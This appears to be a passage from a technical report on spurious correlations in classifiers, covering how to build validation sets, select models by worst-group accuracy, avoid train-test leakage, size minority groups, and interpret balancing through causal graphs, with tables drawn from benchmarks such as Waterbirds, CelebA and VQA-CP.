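The validation data can be a random subset of the skewed training set, a subset of it with groups of equal size, or a separate dataset built like the test set.

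### How the score changes the choice

Suppose a researcher has two trained models and 1,000 validation photographs in the proportions of the invented bird collection. One model relies mostly on the background, and the other on the bird:

| | Photographs | Background model, correct | Bird model, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, water | 180 | 178 | 171 |
| Waterbird, land | 20 | 6 | 19 |
| Landbird, water | 20 | 6 | 19 |
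| Landbird, land | 780 | 772 | 741 |
| Average accuracy | | 96.2% | 95.0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 30% | 95% |

Using the same photographs, a researcher who selects models by average accuracy keeps the background model, while selecting by worst-group accuracy keeps the bird model. Calculating worst-group accuracy requires knowing the background of each photograph.

If the researcher cuts this set down to 20 photographs per group, the bird model also has the higher average accuracy, at 95% compared with about 64%. As with classes, averaging the four group accuracies on the full set gives the same result on average without discarding any photographs. A balanced subset is therefore mainly a convenience, for example when the training software can only report average accuracy.

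Validation data built like the test set can include more minority examples than could be held out from the training set. If the test set is balanced, average accuracy on this validation data favours a model that relies on the bird itself. If the test set is reversed, with 95% of the birds on the "wrong" background, average accuracy can favour a model that predicts the opposite of what the background suggests, since that rule alone is 95% accurate.

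| Source | What average accuracy selects for | Attribute labels needed | What the data give away about the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slice of the skewed training set | Accuracy under the training correlation, including any gain from the shortcut | None, unless the researcher wants worst-group accuracy | Nothing |
| Group-balanced slice of the training set | Accuracy averaged equally over the groups | Enough to find examples of every group | Which attribute the test is about |
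| Separate data built like the test set | Accuracy under the test correlation | Those used to build the set | The attribute, and the direction and strength of its new correlation with the label |

### The unusual validation set in Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds validation set from a random 20% of the original CUB training photographs, but gave these birds the same balanced backgrounds as the test set. Of its 1,199 images, 133 show waterbirds on land, which is more than in the much larger training set. With the training set's proportions, it would have had about 13.

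They did this to measure the rare groups more accurately and to compare training methods with stable settings. They warned that in most applications, researchers would divide the available training data at random, leaving the validation set as skewed as the training set and making tuning by worst-group accuracy harder and noisier. CelebA and MultiNLI are closer to that situation. CelebA's official validation set has 19,867 photographs, only 182 of which show blond men.

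Success on Waterbirds "without attribute labels" can therefore be misleading. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% when the validation attribute labels are used to select the model, and 89.3% when the model is selected by average validation accuracy instead. The drop is small, but the validation images already had balanced backgrounds, and the paper limits its conclusion to validation data that are representative of the test data. On a skewed validation set, selecting by average accuracy could favour a model that relies on the shortcut.

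### What average accuracy costs

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured how much worst-group accuracy they would have lost if they had chosen their models by average validation accuracy. The table gives percentages averaged over their four datasets, and the third column is the second minus the fourth. It includes Just Train Twice, which trains one model briefly and then trains a second on data that repeats many times the examples the first got wrong.

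| Training | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |
| Class resampling | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| Group resampling | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |

Ordinary training with a well-chosen model (73.5%) did better than every other method with a badly chosen one, including the two kinds of group balancing and group DRO, which use an attribute label for every training example. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that attribute labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. When labels are expensive, this favors labeling the validation set, which in CelebA is only about an eighth the size of the training set.

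The size of the loss depends on how much the candidates differ. For class resampling on CivilComments, worst-group accuracy ranged from 52.6% to 68.3% even among the five best combinations of settings. The averages also include Waterbirds, where balanced backgrounds in the validation set probably made average accuracy a better guide.

### Choosing without attribute labels

A researcher without attribute labels can still use the class labels to decide when to stop training. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared several stopping rules that use validation data without attributes, in a study that trained more than 10,000 models using 20 training methods on 12 datasets. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with stopping at the best possible moment. The average covers six datasets. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays.

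| Stop when this is best | Average loss | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Mean of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Difference between the class accuracies | 2.7 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| AUROC | 8.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 |

The two invented bird models help explain why worst-class accuracy works so well. Waterbirds on land are 2% of the validation photographs but 10% of the waterbirds, so mistakes on them lower waterbird accuracy five times as much as they lower overall accuracy. The background model gets 184 of the 200 waterbirds right, or 92%, and the bird model gets 95%, so the bird model has the higher worst-class accuracy.

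It would not have done so if the bird model had been right on only 91% of each group. The method is also weaker when the minority group is a small part of its class. In MultiNLI, which is not among the six datasets in the table, sentence pairs with a negation word make up 2.2% of the class in which the second sentence follows from the first. A model could get all of them wrong and lose only about two points of accuracy on that class.

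Overall accuracy isn't always a bad guide either. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, using it lost 1.9 points, while using worst-class accuracy lost 1.5. Even the smallest group makes up 8.6% of the training set, so mistakes on it noticeably lower the average. The losses also varied a lot between models. On CelebA, the loss from using worst-class accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, which was larger than the average loss.

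#### What newer methods do

Many recent methods train without attribute labels but still need them to choose a model. Park and colleagues chose the best checkpoint (a saved version of a model) by worst-group accuracy for every method they compared, including those designed to work without groups. This makes the comparison fair, but the scores don't show how well those methods would do if no attribute labels were available.

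*SpurCon* (2026), a paper on medical images, uses a stricter rule. It favours settings with high average worst-group accuracy over several runs, stable results between runs, and competitive average accuracy, so a setting that did well once by luck is less likely to be chosen. Luck can matter a great deal when minority groups are small. In one experiment in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, for example, the validation set had only two minority examples. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), a paper on learning from data with several groups, recommends tuning for the measure that matters in the application if there are enough validation data, and often for overall loss if there are not.

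Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, replace the attribute labels with groups that their model finds. After a first round of training, they send correctly classified examples to an "easy" branch and misclassified ones to a "hard" branch, then train the branches further. On Waterbirds, 82% of the landbirds on water ended up in hard branches. To decide whether to add another level of branches, they divide the validation examples by predicted branch and take the lowest branch accuracy. They report that this figure closely tracks the true worst-group accuracy on their benchmarks. The approach depends on the model making its early mistakes mostly on minority examples, which is more likely when the shortcut is strong and easy to learn.

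### Retraining the last layer on validation data

Some methods use the validation set to fit part of the model. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced the best known of these, deep feature reweighting, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. A neural network classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and its last layer combines these into a prediction. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network on the skewed data in the ordinary way, freeze everything except the last layer, and fit a new last layer to the features of a small set of held-out examples with equally sized groups.

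This can work because a network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the core feature too. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations and tested them with the birds on their backgrounds and on plain grey. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

| Birds on their usual background in training | Tested on natural backgrounds | Tested on grey |
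|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

On images without backgrounds, even the network trained without minority examples classified the birds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. Its features contained the information needed to identify the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Fitting a new last layer to balanced data can change those weights.

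The method cannot bring back a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues also used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object, the core feature, in the bottom half. When the 0 or 1 matched the label in every training image, they could still read the core feature from the network's features if it was another digit or a piece of clothing. This worked less well when it was a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than a 0 or 1.

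Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out examples work much better for this step than reused training examples. A likely reason is that the network has memorised the exceptions in its training set, so its features may make them easy to classify for reasons that don't apply to new photographs.

#### Why the validation set becomes training data

If researchers fit the last layer to the validation set, that set becomes training data, so the model's accuracy on it is likely to be higher than on new examples. If they also need to choose a checkpoint or a setting, they should hold out part of the set for that choice.

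The change also affects comparisons between methods. Group subsampling keeps only 224 photographs from the Waterbirds training set, while a balanced subset of the validation set has 532, with 133 from each of the four groups. If last-layer retraining on the validation set does better than group subsampling on the training set, the extra minority photographs may be part of the reason. A fair comparison would give both methods the same photographs.

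Attribute labels still matter for this step. Yang and colleagues ran deep feature reweighting without attribute labels, balancing only the classes, and got worst-group accuracy of 89.0% on Waterbirds and 73.7% on CelebA. Garg and colleagues list 92.1% and 86.9% for the version that uses attribute labels in the validation set. The figures come from different experiments, but the much larger gap on CelebA makes sense because its validation groups, unlike those in Waterbirds, are still unequal after class balancing.

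Later methods divide the data differently. Ye and colleagues used half of the validation set to correct their classifier and found that a larger and more diverse share helped further on Waterbirds. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) fit a new last layer to every saved checkpoint and kept the checkpoint and layer with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They did this because a checkpoint with a poor last layer may still have the best features, and ranking checkpoints before refitting would discard it.

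Wang and colleagues use the same validation set to fit the layers, tune them and choose the best one, so the chosen one's validation score will tend to be too high. Its test score can still be sound if the test set played no part in these steps. Wang and colleagues report an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best other method with the same access to attribute labels. However, their main comparison takes the other methods' scores from earlier papers, which didn't all use the validation data in the same way.

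### Choosing models on the test set

Some benchmarks have no validation set, which tempts researchers to choose their models on the test set. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that most published work on VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images, did this. The creators of VQA-CP wanted to stop models from guessing answers from the wording of the question. They sorted the questions in an existing dataset, VQA v2, into 65 types by their first few words, then re-split them so that each type had different common answers in training and testing.

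In this report's terms, the question type is the spurious attribute and the answer is the label. The test set approximately reverses the training correlation between them, so if the usual training answer to a type of question is "yes", the usual test answer is "no".

Teney and colleagues showed how easily a method can exploit this. One of their programs ignores the image and reads only enough of the question to identify its type. It then guesses at random, but gives the rare training answers the highest probability. They tested this and other simple methods on the test set and on 8,000 questions held out from the training set. These are the accuracies on yes/no questions:

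| Method | Held-out training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses, training frequencies | 70.1% | 25.9% |
| Random guesses, inverted frequencies | 55.4% | 83.3% |
| Ordinary model | 79.5% | 43.0% |
| Ordinary model with its top answer ruled out | 44.1% | 82.4% |

Inverted guessing scored more than ten points higher on the test questions than the best published method in their comparison, which scored 72.8%. Ruling out an ordinary model's top answer worked almost as well. Neither trick improves the model's understanding of images, and both do badly on questions where the training correlation holds.

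Researchers can use a similar trick by accident. Teney and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for answering correctly when the question came with a random image. They followed the common practice of choosing the strength of the penalty on the test set. The strength with the best overall test accuracy gave 55.4%, higher than any published result in their comparison. But on the held-out training questions, this model scored 54.2%, while the ordinary one scored 64.7%. When they instead chose the strength by accuracy on the harder questions, those not answered with "yes", "no" or a number, the penalty was weaker and the model scored 59.3% on the held-out questions.

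Many papers missed such losses because they measured ordinary performance after retraining the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more evenly distributed. In that test, the heavily penalised model scored 57.2% and the ordinary one 59.9%. The loss was less than three points instead of more than ten because the retrained model had less of a correlation to invert.

Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same model on the changed test set and on a random sample held out from its training data. Accuracy on the held-out sample can't be used to predict accuracy on the test set, but it can expose a model that has only learned to reverse the correlation in its training data. They also recommend that future benchmarks vary the type and strength of the changed correlations, so that no single trick works on all of them.

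A separate validation set with the same reversal would stop researchers from fitting their choices to particular test questions, but they could still learn from it that inverted answers score well. Anyone who knows how the benchmark was built could write an inverted rule without seeing any test answers. When the final test is a reversed set, it is safer to choose the model by worst-group accuracy or by accuracy on balanced data. With two equal classes, an inverted rule scores 0% on its worst group and 50% on a balanced set.

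### The order of operations

A good validation set is of little use if copies of its examples, or close relatives of them, are also in the training set. Researchers can avoid most such leaks by preparing the data in this order:

1. Separate the data by person, source or problem, so that related examples stay together.
2. Reserve minority examples for the test set.
3. Set aside validation data from what remains, again keeping related examples together.
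4. Balance the training set by discarding, repeating, weighting or editing examples.

For their mathematics task, Matton and colleagues drew 3,200 problems at random from 5,176 suitable ones and assigned 1,750 to training, 150 to validation and 1,300 to testing. They chose the two solutions to each problem and added the user's opinions only after making this split.

Every problem has exactly one correct and one incorrect solution. If the 6,400 solutions had been split at random in the same proportions, about 55% of the test solutions would have had their partner in the training set (3,500 of the other 6,399 solutions are training examples). A model that had memorized the label of one solution could give its partner the opposite label. It could get many test answers right without checking any mathematics, and the user's opinion would seem to influence it less than it really does.

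Which examples count as related depends on the task. Medical images from one patient should go in the same split, as should photographs of one bird. It is also sensible to keep all the data from one source in the same split, unless the source is the spurious attribute. To test whether a model relies on the hospital, researchers need patients from each hospital in both the training and test sets, so they should split the data by patient.

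Minority examples are scarce, and they matter most in the test set. The invented collection has 20 waterbirds on land. A random 60/20/20 split would put about 12 in training, 4 in validation and 4 in testing. A researcher might instead reserve 10 for testing and 5 for validation. That would leave only 5 among about 113 training waterbirds, lowering their share of the class from 10% to about 4% and strengthening the correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds in the training set. Any report of the experiment should therefore give the group sizes after the split.

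Matton and colleagues faced a similar shortage of paralegal biographies. For their test set, they used every paralegal biography in the development and test splits of Bias in Bios that met their conditions. The validation biographies came from the original training split, so choosing when to stop training used none of the scarce test biographies. The researchers also removed exact duplicates, which could otherwise have ended up in more than one set.

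#### What leaks when balancing comes first

Repeating examples before the split causes the most obvious leak. To give every group in the invented collection 780 photographs, a researcher would have to include 39 copies of each of the 20 photographs of waterbirds on land. If a random fifth of the enlarged collection then became the test set, the chance that all 39 copies of a given photograph ended up in the same set would be about 1 in 6,000. All 20 photographs would almost certainly appear in both the training and test sets.

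A network could then memorise these photographs and score close to 100% on the minority groups, even if it relied on the background to classify every new bird. The test would measure training accuracy, which can be far higher than accuracy on new photographs.

Edited copies cause the same problem, but a search for exact duplicates won't find them. For example, the training set might contain a version of a biography that describes a man, while the test set contains a version that describes a woman. All versions of a biography should go in the same split, as should all composite images made from one photograph of a bird.

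Discarding examples before splitting creates no copies, but it wastes data. If a researcher cuts every group to 20 photographs and then tests on a fifth of them, each group has only 4 test photographs. The training set is also balanced, so the test can't show whether a model would have learned the shortcut from skewed data. A researcher who uses weights instead should calculate them from the training counts alone, because weights based on the whole collection let the test labels influence training.

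## How many examples does each group need?

Each group needs enough examples that chance alone is unlikely to produce the difference the researcher is looking for. If a model's true accuracy on a group is a, and the test set contains n independent examples of that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(a(1 − a)/n).

The rarest group in the Waterbirds training set has 56 examples. If a model's true accuracy a on that group is 0.8, the standard error with 56 examples is √(0.8 × 0.2/56), or 5.3 percentage points. The same group has 642 examples in the test set, which reduces the standard error to 1.6 points. About 95% of measured scores fall within two standard errors of the true value, so the model could easily score 70% or 90% on 56 examples, but should score between 77% and 83% on 642.

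The table turns the formula round and gives the number of examples needed for a chosen 95% margin of error:

| Margin of error | True accuracy 50% | True accuracy 80% | True accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 62 | 19 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 246 | 73 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 683 | 203 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 1,537 | 457 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many examples. The formula is unreliable when a model makes only a few mistakes. If the model gets all 19 examples right, the estimated standard error is zero, which is too small. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 83% to 100% in that case.

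Groups shrink quickly when researchers define them by several attributes at once. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives a case from diabetes data in which almost half of the groups have fewer than 25 examples.

### Why the lowest score reads low

Suppose a model is 85% accurate on each of four groups, and a researcher tests it on 133 examples from each. Each group's measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.1 points. On average, the lowest of the four scores will be about one standard error below the true value, so the measured worst-group accuracy will average about 82%, even though the true accuracy is 85% in every group.

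More groups or smaller ones make this worse. These are approximate expected minimums when every group's true accuracy is 85%:

| Number of groups | 56 examples each | 133 examples each | 642 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 83.5% |
| 16 | 76.1% | 79.3% | 82.5% |
| 64 | 73.0% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) give the expected minimum score across m groups as μ − σ√(2 log m), where μ is the mean score and σ its standard deviation. This approximation is meant for large numbers of groups, and for four groups of 133 examples it gives about 80%, which is too low. They also point out that having more groups makes it more likely that one really is hard, in which case the low score is correct.

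Other summaries of group differences have the same problem. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures exaggerate the differences between groups, especially when some groups are small, and that researchers may end up correcting a model that performs equally well on all groups. Leaving out the small groups avoids the noise, but then nobody checks how the model performs on them.

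The error is largest for models with similar true accuracy on every group, because any of the groups could come out lowest. Suppose one model is 85% accurate on all four groups, while another is 83% accurate on one and 95% on the other three. With 133 examples per group, the first has an expected measured worst-group accuracy of about 82% and the second of about 83%, so the second scores higher on average even though its true worst-group accuracy is lower. This puts methods that even out accuracy across groups at a disadvantage.

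A researcher can avoid this by using half of the test set to find the worst group and the other half to measure its accuracy, though this makes the standard error larger. Reporting every group's score with its size also helps.

#### Choosing between models

Noise in the validation set affects which model the researcher keeps. If 20 models all have a true accuracy of 85% on a group with 133 validation examples, and their mistakes are unrelated, one of them will get the highest score by chance, and that score will be more than five points too high on average.

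Mussard and colleagues tried to make the choice of settings more stable by averaging the three lowest group scores. Their images show subjects such as birds or aircraft in different artistic styles, with the subject as the label and the style as the spurious attribute. With 64 groups, choosing settings for group subsampling by this average gave higher final worst-group accuracy on five of six datasets than choosing by the single lowest group score. The gains ranged from 1 to 10 points, and the smallest was well within the error. With only four groups, the two methods did not differ significantly, as expected, because the average then leaves out only the best group.

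### Comparing two methods

The standard error of a difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Sagawa and colleagues report standard errors for worst-group accuracy, shown here in brackets, for group resampling and group DRO:

| Dataset | Group resampling | Group DRO | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
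| Waterbirds | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| CelebA | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| MultiNLI | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) | 12.9 | 2.1 |

By this calculation, the difference on MultiNLI is far too large to be due to chance, the one on Waterbirds is borderline, and the one on CelebA could well be due to chance. CelebA is much larger than Waterbirds, but its standard errors imply that only about 180 of its test photographs show blond men.

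The last column is probably too cautious, because both methods were tested on the same examples. An example that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, and a paired comparison takes this into account by looking only at the examples on which the two disagree. Suppose model A is right on 514 of 642 waterbirds on land and model B on 546, a difference of five points. If B alone is right on 52 photographs and A alone on 20, the standard error of the difference is

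√(52 + 20 − (52 − 20)²/642)/642,

or 1.3 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 2.1.

#### Resampling by problem or person

These formulas all assume independent examples, but a test set often contains several examples from one source. Suppose 150 patients each contribute 40 slices of a scan. If the correlation between a model's results on two slices from the same patient is ρ = 0.3, the variance is 1 + 39ρ = 12.7 times as large as for independent slices. The 6,000 slices then give an estimate about as precise as 470 independent ones would.

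When several items come from the same patient or problem, researchers can use a clustered bootstrap, which redraws whole patients or problems instead of single items. For the mathematics task, Matton and colleagues drew test problems at random with replacement and kept both the correct and the incorrect solution to each. They then scored each of their six models, averaged the six scores, and repeated the procedure 2,000 times. The middle 95% of these averages form the confidence interval. To compare two methods, they used the same draws for both and calculated the difference. For the occupation task, they redrew biographies.

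Ignoring the pairs of solutions could make the interval too wide rather than too narrow. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect solution, so a model that gave both the same verdict would always be right on exactly one of them and would score 50% on any set of problems. Resampling the 2,600 solutions individually would give a standard error of about one percentage point, even though the score has no sampling error.

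Some of the groups are very small. In the reversed biography set, only 15 of the attorneys are men, and an accuracy of 80% on 15 people has a standard error of about 10 points. The main scores pool all 582 biographies, so they are much less noisy than a worst-group score would have been.

#### Seeds and subsamples

A bootstrap of the test set shows how much the score depends on which test examples were chosen. It doesn't show how much the score would change if the researcher retrained the model with a different random seed, which changes, for example, the order of the training examples. Matton and colleagues trained each model with a single seed, so their intervals don't include this variation.

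Discarding examples to balance the training set adds another source of chance, because a different random subset would give a different model. To compare ways of choosing settings, Mussard and colleagues drew ten subsamples of each dataset, with different subjects and styles, and trained with five seeds on each. Even with 50 runs, some of the average worst-group accuracies had standard errors of about five points. On the aircraft images, when they chose settings by worst-group accuracy, the final worst-group accuracy averaged 53% with 4 groups, 69% with 16 and 21% with 64. Accuracy rose from 4 to 16 groups, although the bias of the minimum would have lowered it, so the particular subjects and styles probably mattered a lot.

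Five runs on the same subsample share its peculiarities, so they shouldn't count as five independent results. It is safer to average the five runs on each subsample, then calculate the error from the ten averages. Extra seeds also don't fix a test group that is too small, because every run is scored on the same few examples.

### Sharing out the rare examples

The 50/20/30 re-split of MultiNLI, described earlier, took rare examples away from training so that researchers could measure the rare groups more precisely. Mussard and colleagues count 3,020 sentence pairs in the smallest group of the whole dataset. The first row below shows how a split close to the official proportions would have divided them:

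| Split | Training | Validation | Test | Standard error of a test accuracy of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/5/5 | 2,718 | 151 | 151 | 3.3 points |
| 50/20/30 | 1,521 | 613 | 886 | 1.3 points |

With the second split, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO scored 11.3 points higher than ordinary training on the worst group, which is more than five standard errors of the difference. With 151 test examples, the same gap would have been only about two standard errors.

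No comparable formula gives the number of training examples a group needs, but models clearly generalize worse on small groups. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds models, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. They therefore added C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is an adjustable constant, so that training focused more on the small groups. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. When C was too large, accuracy improved on the small groups but fell on the large ones.

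#### What the average then means

Giving the test set more than its share of rare examples changes the meaning of its average accuracy. Here is an invented model on Waterbirds:

| Group | Accuracy | Share of training set | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, water | 97% | 22.0% | 11% |
| Waterbird, land | 60% | 1.2% | 11% |
| Landbird, water | 80% | 3.8% | 39% |
| Landbird, land | 99% | 73.0% | 39% |

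The plain average over the test photographs is about 87%. To estimate accuracy on the population that the training set came from, the researcher has to use the training shares as weights, as Sagawa and colleagues did:

0.220 × 97 + 0.012 × 60 + 0.038 × 80 + 0.730 × 99 ≈ 97.4%.

The model makes mistakes on fewer than 3% of ordinary photographs, but without this step a reader might think the figure is 13%. The reweighted figure is precise, with a standard error of about 0.2 points, because the rare groups have little weight in it. It relies on each group's test photographs resembling its training photographs, and it describes future use only if the groups keep the same proportions.

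### A study with eight rare training examples

In April 2026, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender published *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which tested five correction methods when minority-group examples were very scarce. For four of the five image datasets, they used only 800 training and 200 validation images. Each dataset had a symmetric version with two minority groups and an asymmetric version with one. Each minority group made up 1% of the images, or 8 training images and 2 validation images.

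The test sets were much larger:

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Smallest test group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 400 |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark | 4,850 |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in a tissue sample | Hospital | 1,700 |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender | 165 |

The fifth collection, photographs of ovarian follicles, was too small for this design, so Delzer and Bender used all 1,507 images in their natural proportions and kept 10% for testing.

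With so few validation images, the scores used to choose a model were very coarse. Delzer and Bender mostly chose models by the unweighted average of the four group accuracies, and a single minority image shifts that average by 12.5 points. A model that classifies half of a minority group correctly has a 25% chance of getting both of that group's validation images right. Among ten such models with unrelated mistakes, there is a 94% chance that at least one gets both right.

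One method removes the direction that encodes the attribute from the network's internal representation, at a layer the researcher chooses. On the asymmetric version of CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest at layer 1 and test accuracy at layer 6, so choosing the layer by validation accuracy gave the wrong one. On Squares, where two images can represent a group fairly well, both accuracies peaked at layer 1.

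Few images were available for retraining the last layer. On the symmetric Squares data, with 8 images per group, retraining raised average group accuracy only from 51.1% to 52.1%. On the follicles, with 93 per group, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.7%. The number of images is probably not the only thing that limited the gains. Delzer and Bender took the images from the training set to keep the comparison fair, and on most datasets the network had already memorised them.

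The most consistent method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, adds examples to the rare groups by generating edited images and having a teacher label them. It had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine dataset versions and reached 94.5% on symmetric Squares. In these experiments the teacher was a model trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert, which was an advantage the other methods lacked.

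Large test groups make only the bigger differences in accuracy trustworthy. On symmetric CelebA Blond, retraining the last layer lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%, a difference of four photographs out of 165. Delzer and Bender also started from only one trained network for each dataset version, so even the precise test scores don't show how the methods would rank if that network were trained again.

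## When does balancing an attribute make a model ignore it?

After joint balancing, the attribute alone no longer helps predict the label, but a model trained on the balanced data may still use it in combination with other features, or turn to another shortcut. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, a 2024 paper by Jessica Schrouff and colleagues at Google DeepMind, shows that the outcome depends on how the label, the attribute and the input came to be related, which it describes with causal graphs.

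### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram of variables connected by arrows. An arrow from rain to wet streets means that changing the rain would change how wet the streets are, even if everything else stayed the same. Rain also makes people open umbrellas, so umbrellas and wet streets occur together. There is no arrow between them, since closing the umbrellas wouldn't dry the streets.

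Labels and attributes are often related indirectly. Where a photographer works affects both which birds appear and what is behind them, but changing the background wouldn't change a bird's species. Schrouff and colleagues call a correlation *purely spurious* if it arises only in such indirect ways.

They divide the input into three parts: the core feature, the background, which depends on the attribute but not on the label, and an *entangled* part, which depends on both. In photographs of bears, the animal's shape is a core feature, the snow is background, and the colour of the fur is entangled because it depends on both the kind of bear and its environment.

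The causal direction between the label and the core feature also matters. In an *anti-causal* task, the label causes the core feature, as when a bird has webbed feet because it is a duck. In a *causal* task, the core feature causes the label, as when the text of a review influences readers' votes on whether it is helpful. The direction isn't always obvious from the data. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) treats MultiNLI as anti-causal because its annotators wrote the second sentence of each pair to fit a label they had been given.

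### What it means for the error to stay constant

A model's *risk* is its average loss on a given distribution of examples. Schrouff and colleagues call a model *risk-invariant* if its risk is the same for every distribution of the form

P′(X, Y, A) = P(X | Y, A) P′(A | Y) P(Y),

where X is the input. Only P′(A | Y), the frequency of each attribute value within each class, can change. Waterbirds may move from lakes to forests, but they stay equally common, and a waterbird in a forest looks the same in every distribution. Same-correlation, balanced and reversed test sets are three members of this family if they meet those requirements.

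Invariance alone isn't enough, because a classifier that always answers "landbird" is also invariant. It is right on 80% of the invented bird collection, whatever the backgrounds. The paper therefore also examines whether a model is optimal, which here means that no other invariant model has a lower risk.

### Four tasks with different graphs

The paper tests joint balancing on four tasks, each with its own graph. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Own distribution" means test data like the training data. The last two columns show accuracy on test data without the unwanted correlation.

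| Task | Training data | Own distribution | Without the correlation | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with coloured noise | Skewed | 93.7 | 71.7 | 38.0 |
| | Jointly balanced | 87.1 | 88.0 | 83.6 |
| Helpful reviews | Class-balanced | 65.8 | 55.8 | 9.2 |
| | Jointly balanced | 57.4 | 58.3 | 39.9 |
| Digits with a second factor | Jointly balanced | 76.9 | 64.7 | 55.5 |
| Digits with entangled colour | Jointly balanced | 90.3 | 67.2 | 0.0 |

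The appendix defines worst-group accuracy over attribute values alone, but the last row can't fit that definition. If one of two equal groups scored 0%, the average could not exceed 50%. The scores must refer to groups of examples that share both a label and an attribute value.

#### Digits with coloured noise

In this anti-causal task, the networks had to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The label affects the digit's shape, the attribute affects the colour of some noise at the top of the image, and a hidden common cause affects both the label and the attribute. In the skewed training set, the noise was red on 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones.

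Balancing raised worst-group accuracy here from 38.0% to 83.6%, and average accuracy hardly differed between the two test distributions. A linear layer could read the colour from the network's internal representation 99.6% of the time after skewed training, but only 48.6% of the time, no better than guessing, after balanced training. Balancing doesn't always remove the attribute from the representation. For example, Müller and Berens's rebalanced digit network still encoded stroke thickness.

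#### Helpful reviews

The second task was to predict whether Amazon customers had found a clothing review helpful. The text causes the label, and a hidden variable influences both the label and the attribute. The team generated this variable at random and used it to flip some labels. It also influenced the attribute, which was one of two suffixes added to common words, so that "the" became "thexxxx" or "theyyyy".

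Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9% and brought the two average accuracies within a point of each other. The model became much closer to invariant, but its accuracy on its own distribution was 57.4%, compared with 65.8% for the class-balanced model. Schrouff and colleagues take this as a sign that balancing may not give an optimal model.

That comparison overstates the loss, because the 65.8% includes whatever the class-balanced model gained from the suffixes. Without the correlation, the jointly balanced model was slightly more accurate than the class-balanced one. The paper's later experiments with penalties are better evidence that balancing loses useful information.

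#### A second factor tied to the label

The team then added a green cross to the left or right of the coloured digits. The cross was on one side for 80% of the low digits and on the other side for 90% of the high ones, so its position was also correlated with the label. Balancing label and colour did not remove this correlation.

Accuracy fell from 76.9% to 64.7% when the position of the cross no longer helped, so the network had relied on it. Even 76.9% is surprisingly low, because a rule that used only the cross would be right on about 85% of the images where its position helped, and the balanced network in the first experiment had reached 87% without a cross. Poor training may explain part of the low accuracy, but not the drop.

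#### An entangled colour

In the last task, the noise was red if the digit was low and the attribute was 0, and blue otherwise. The researchers had balanced the attribute perfectly, so it was independent of the label in training, but a network could still use colour to predict the label. Every red image showed a low digit, and two-thirds of the blue ones showed a high digit.

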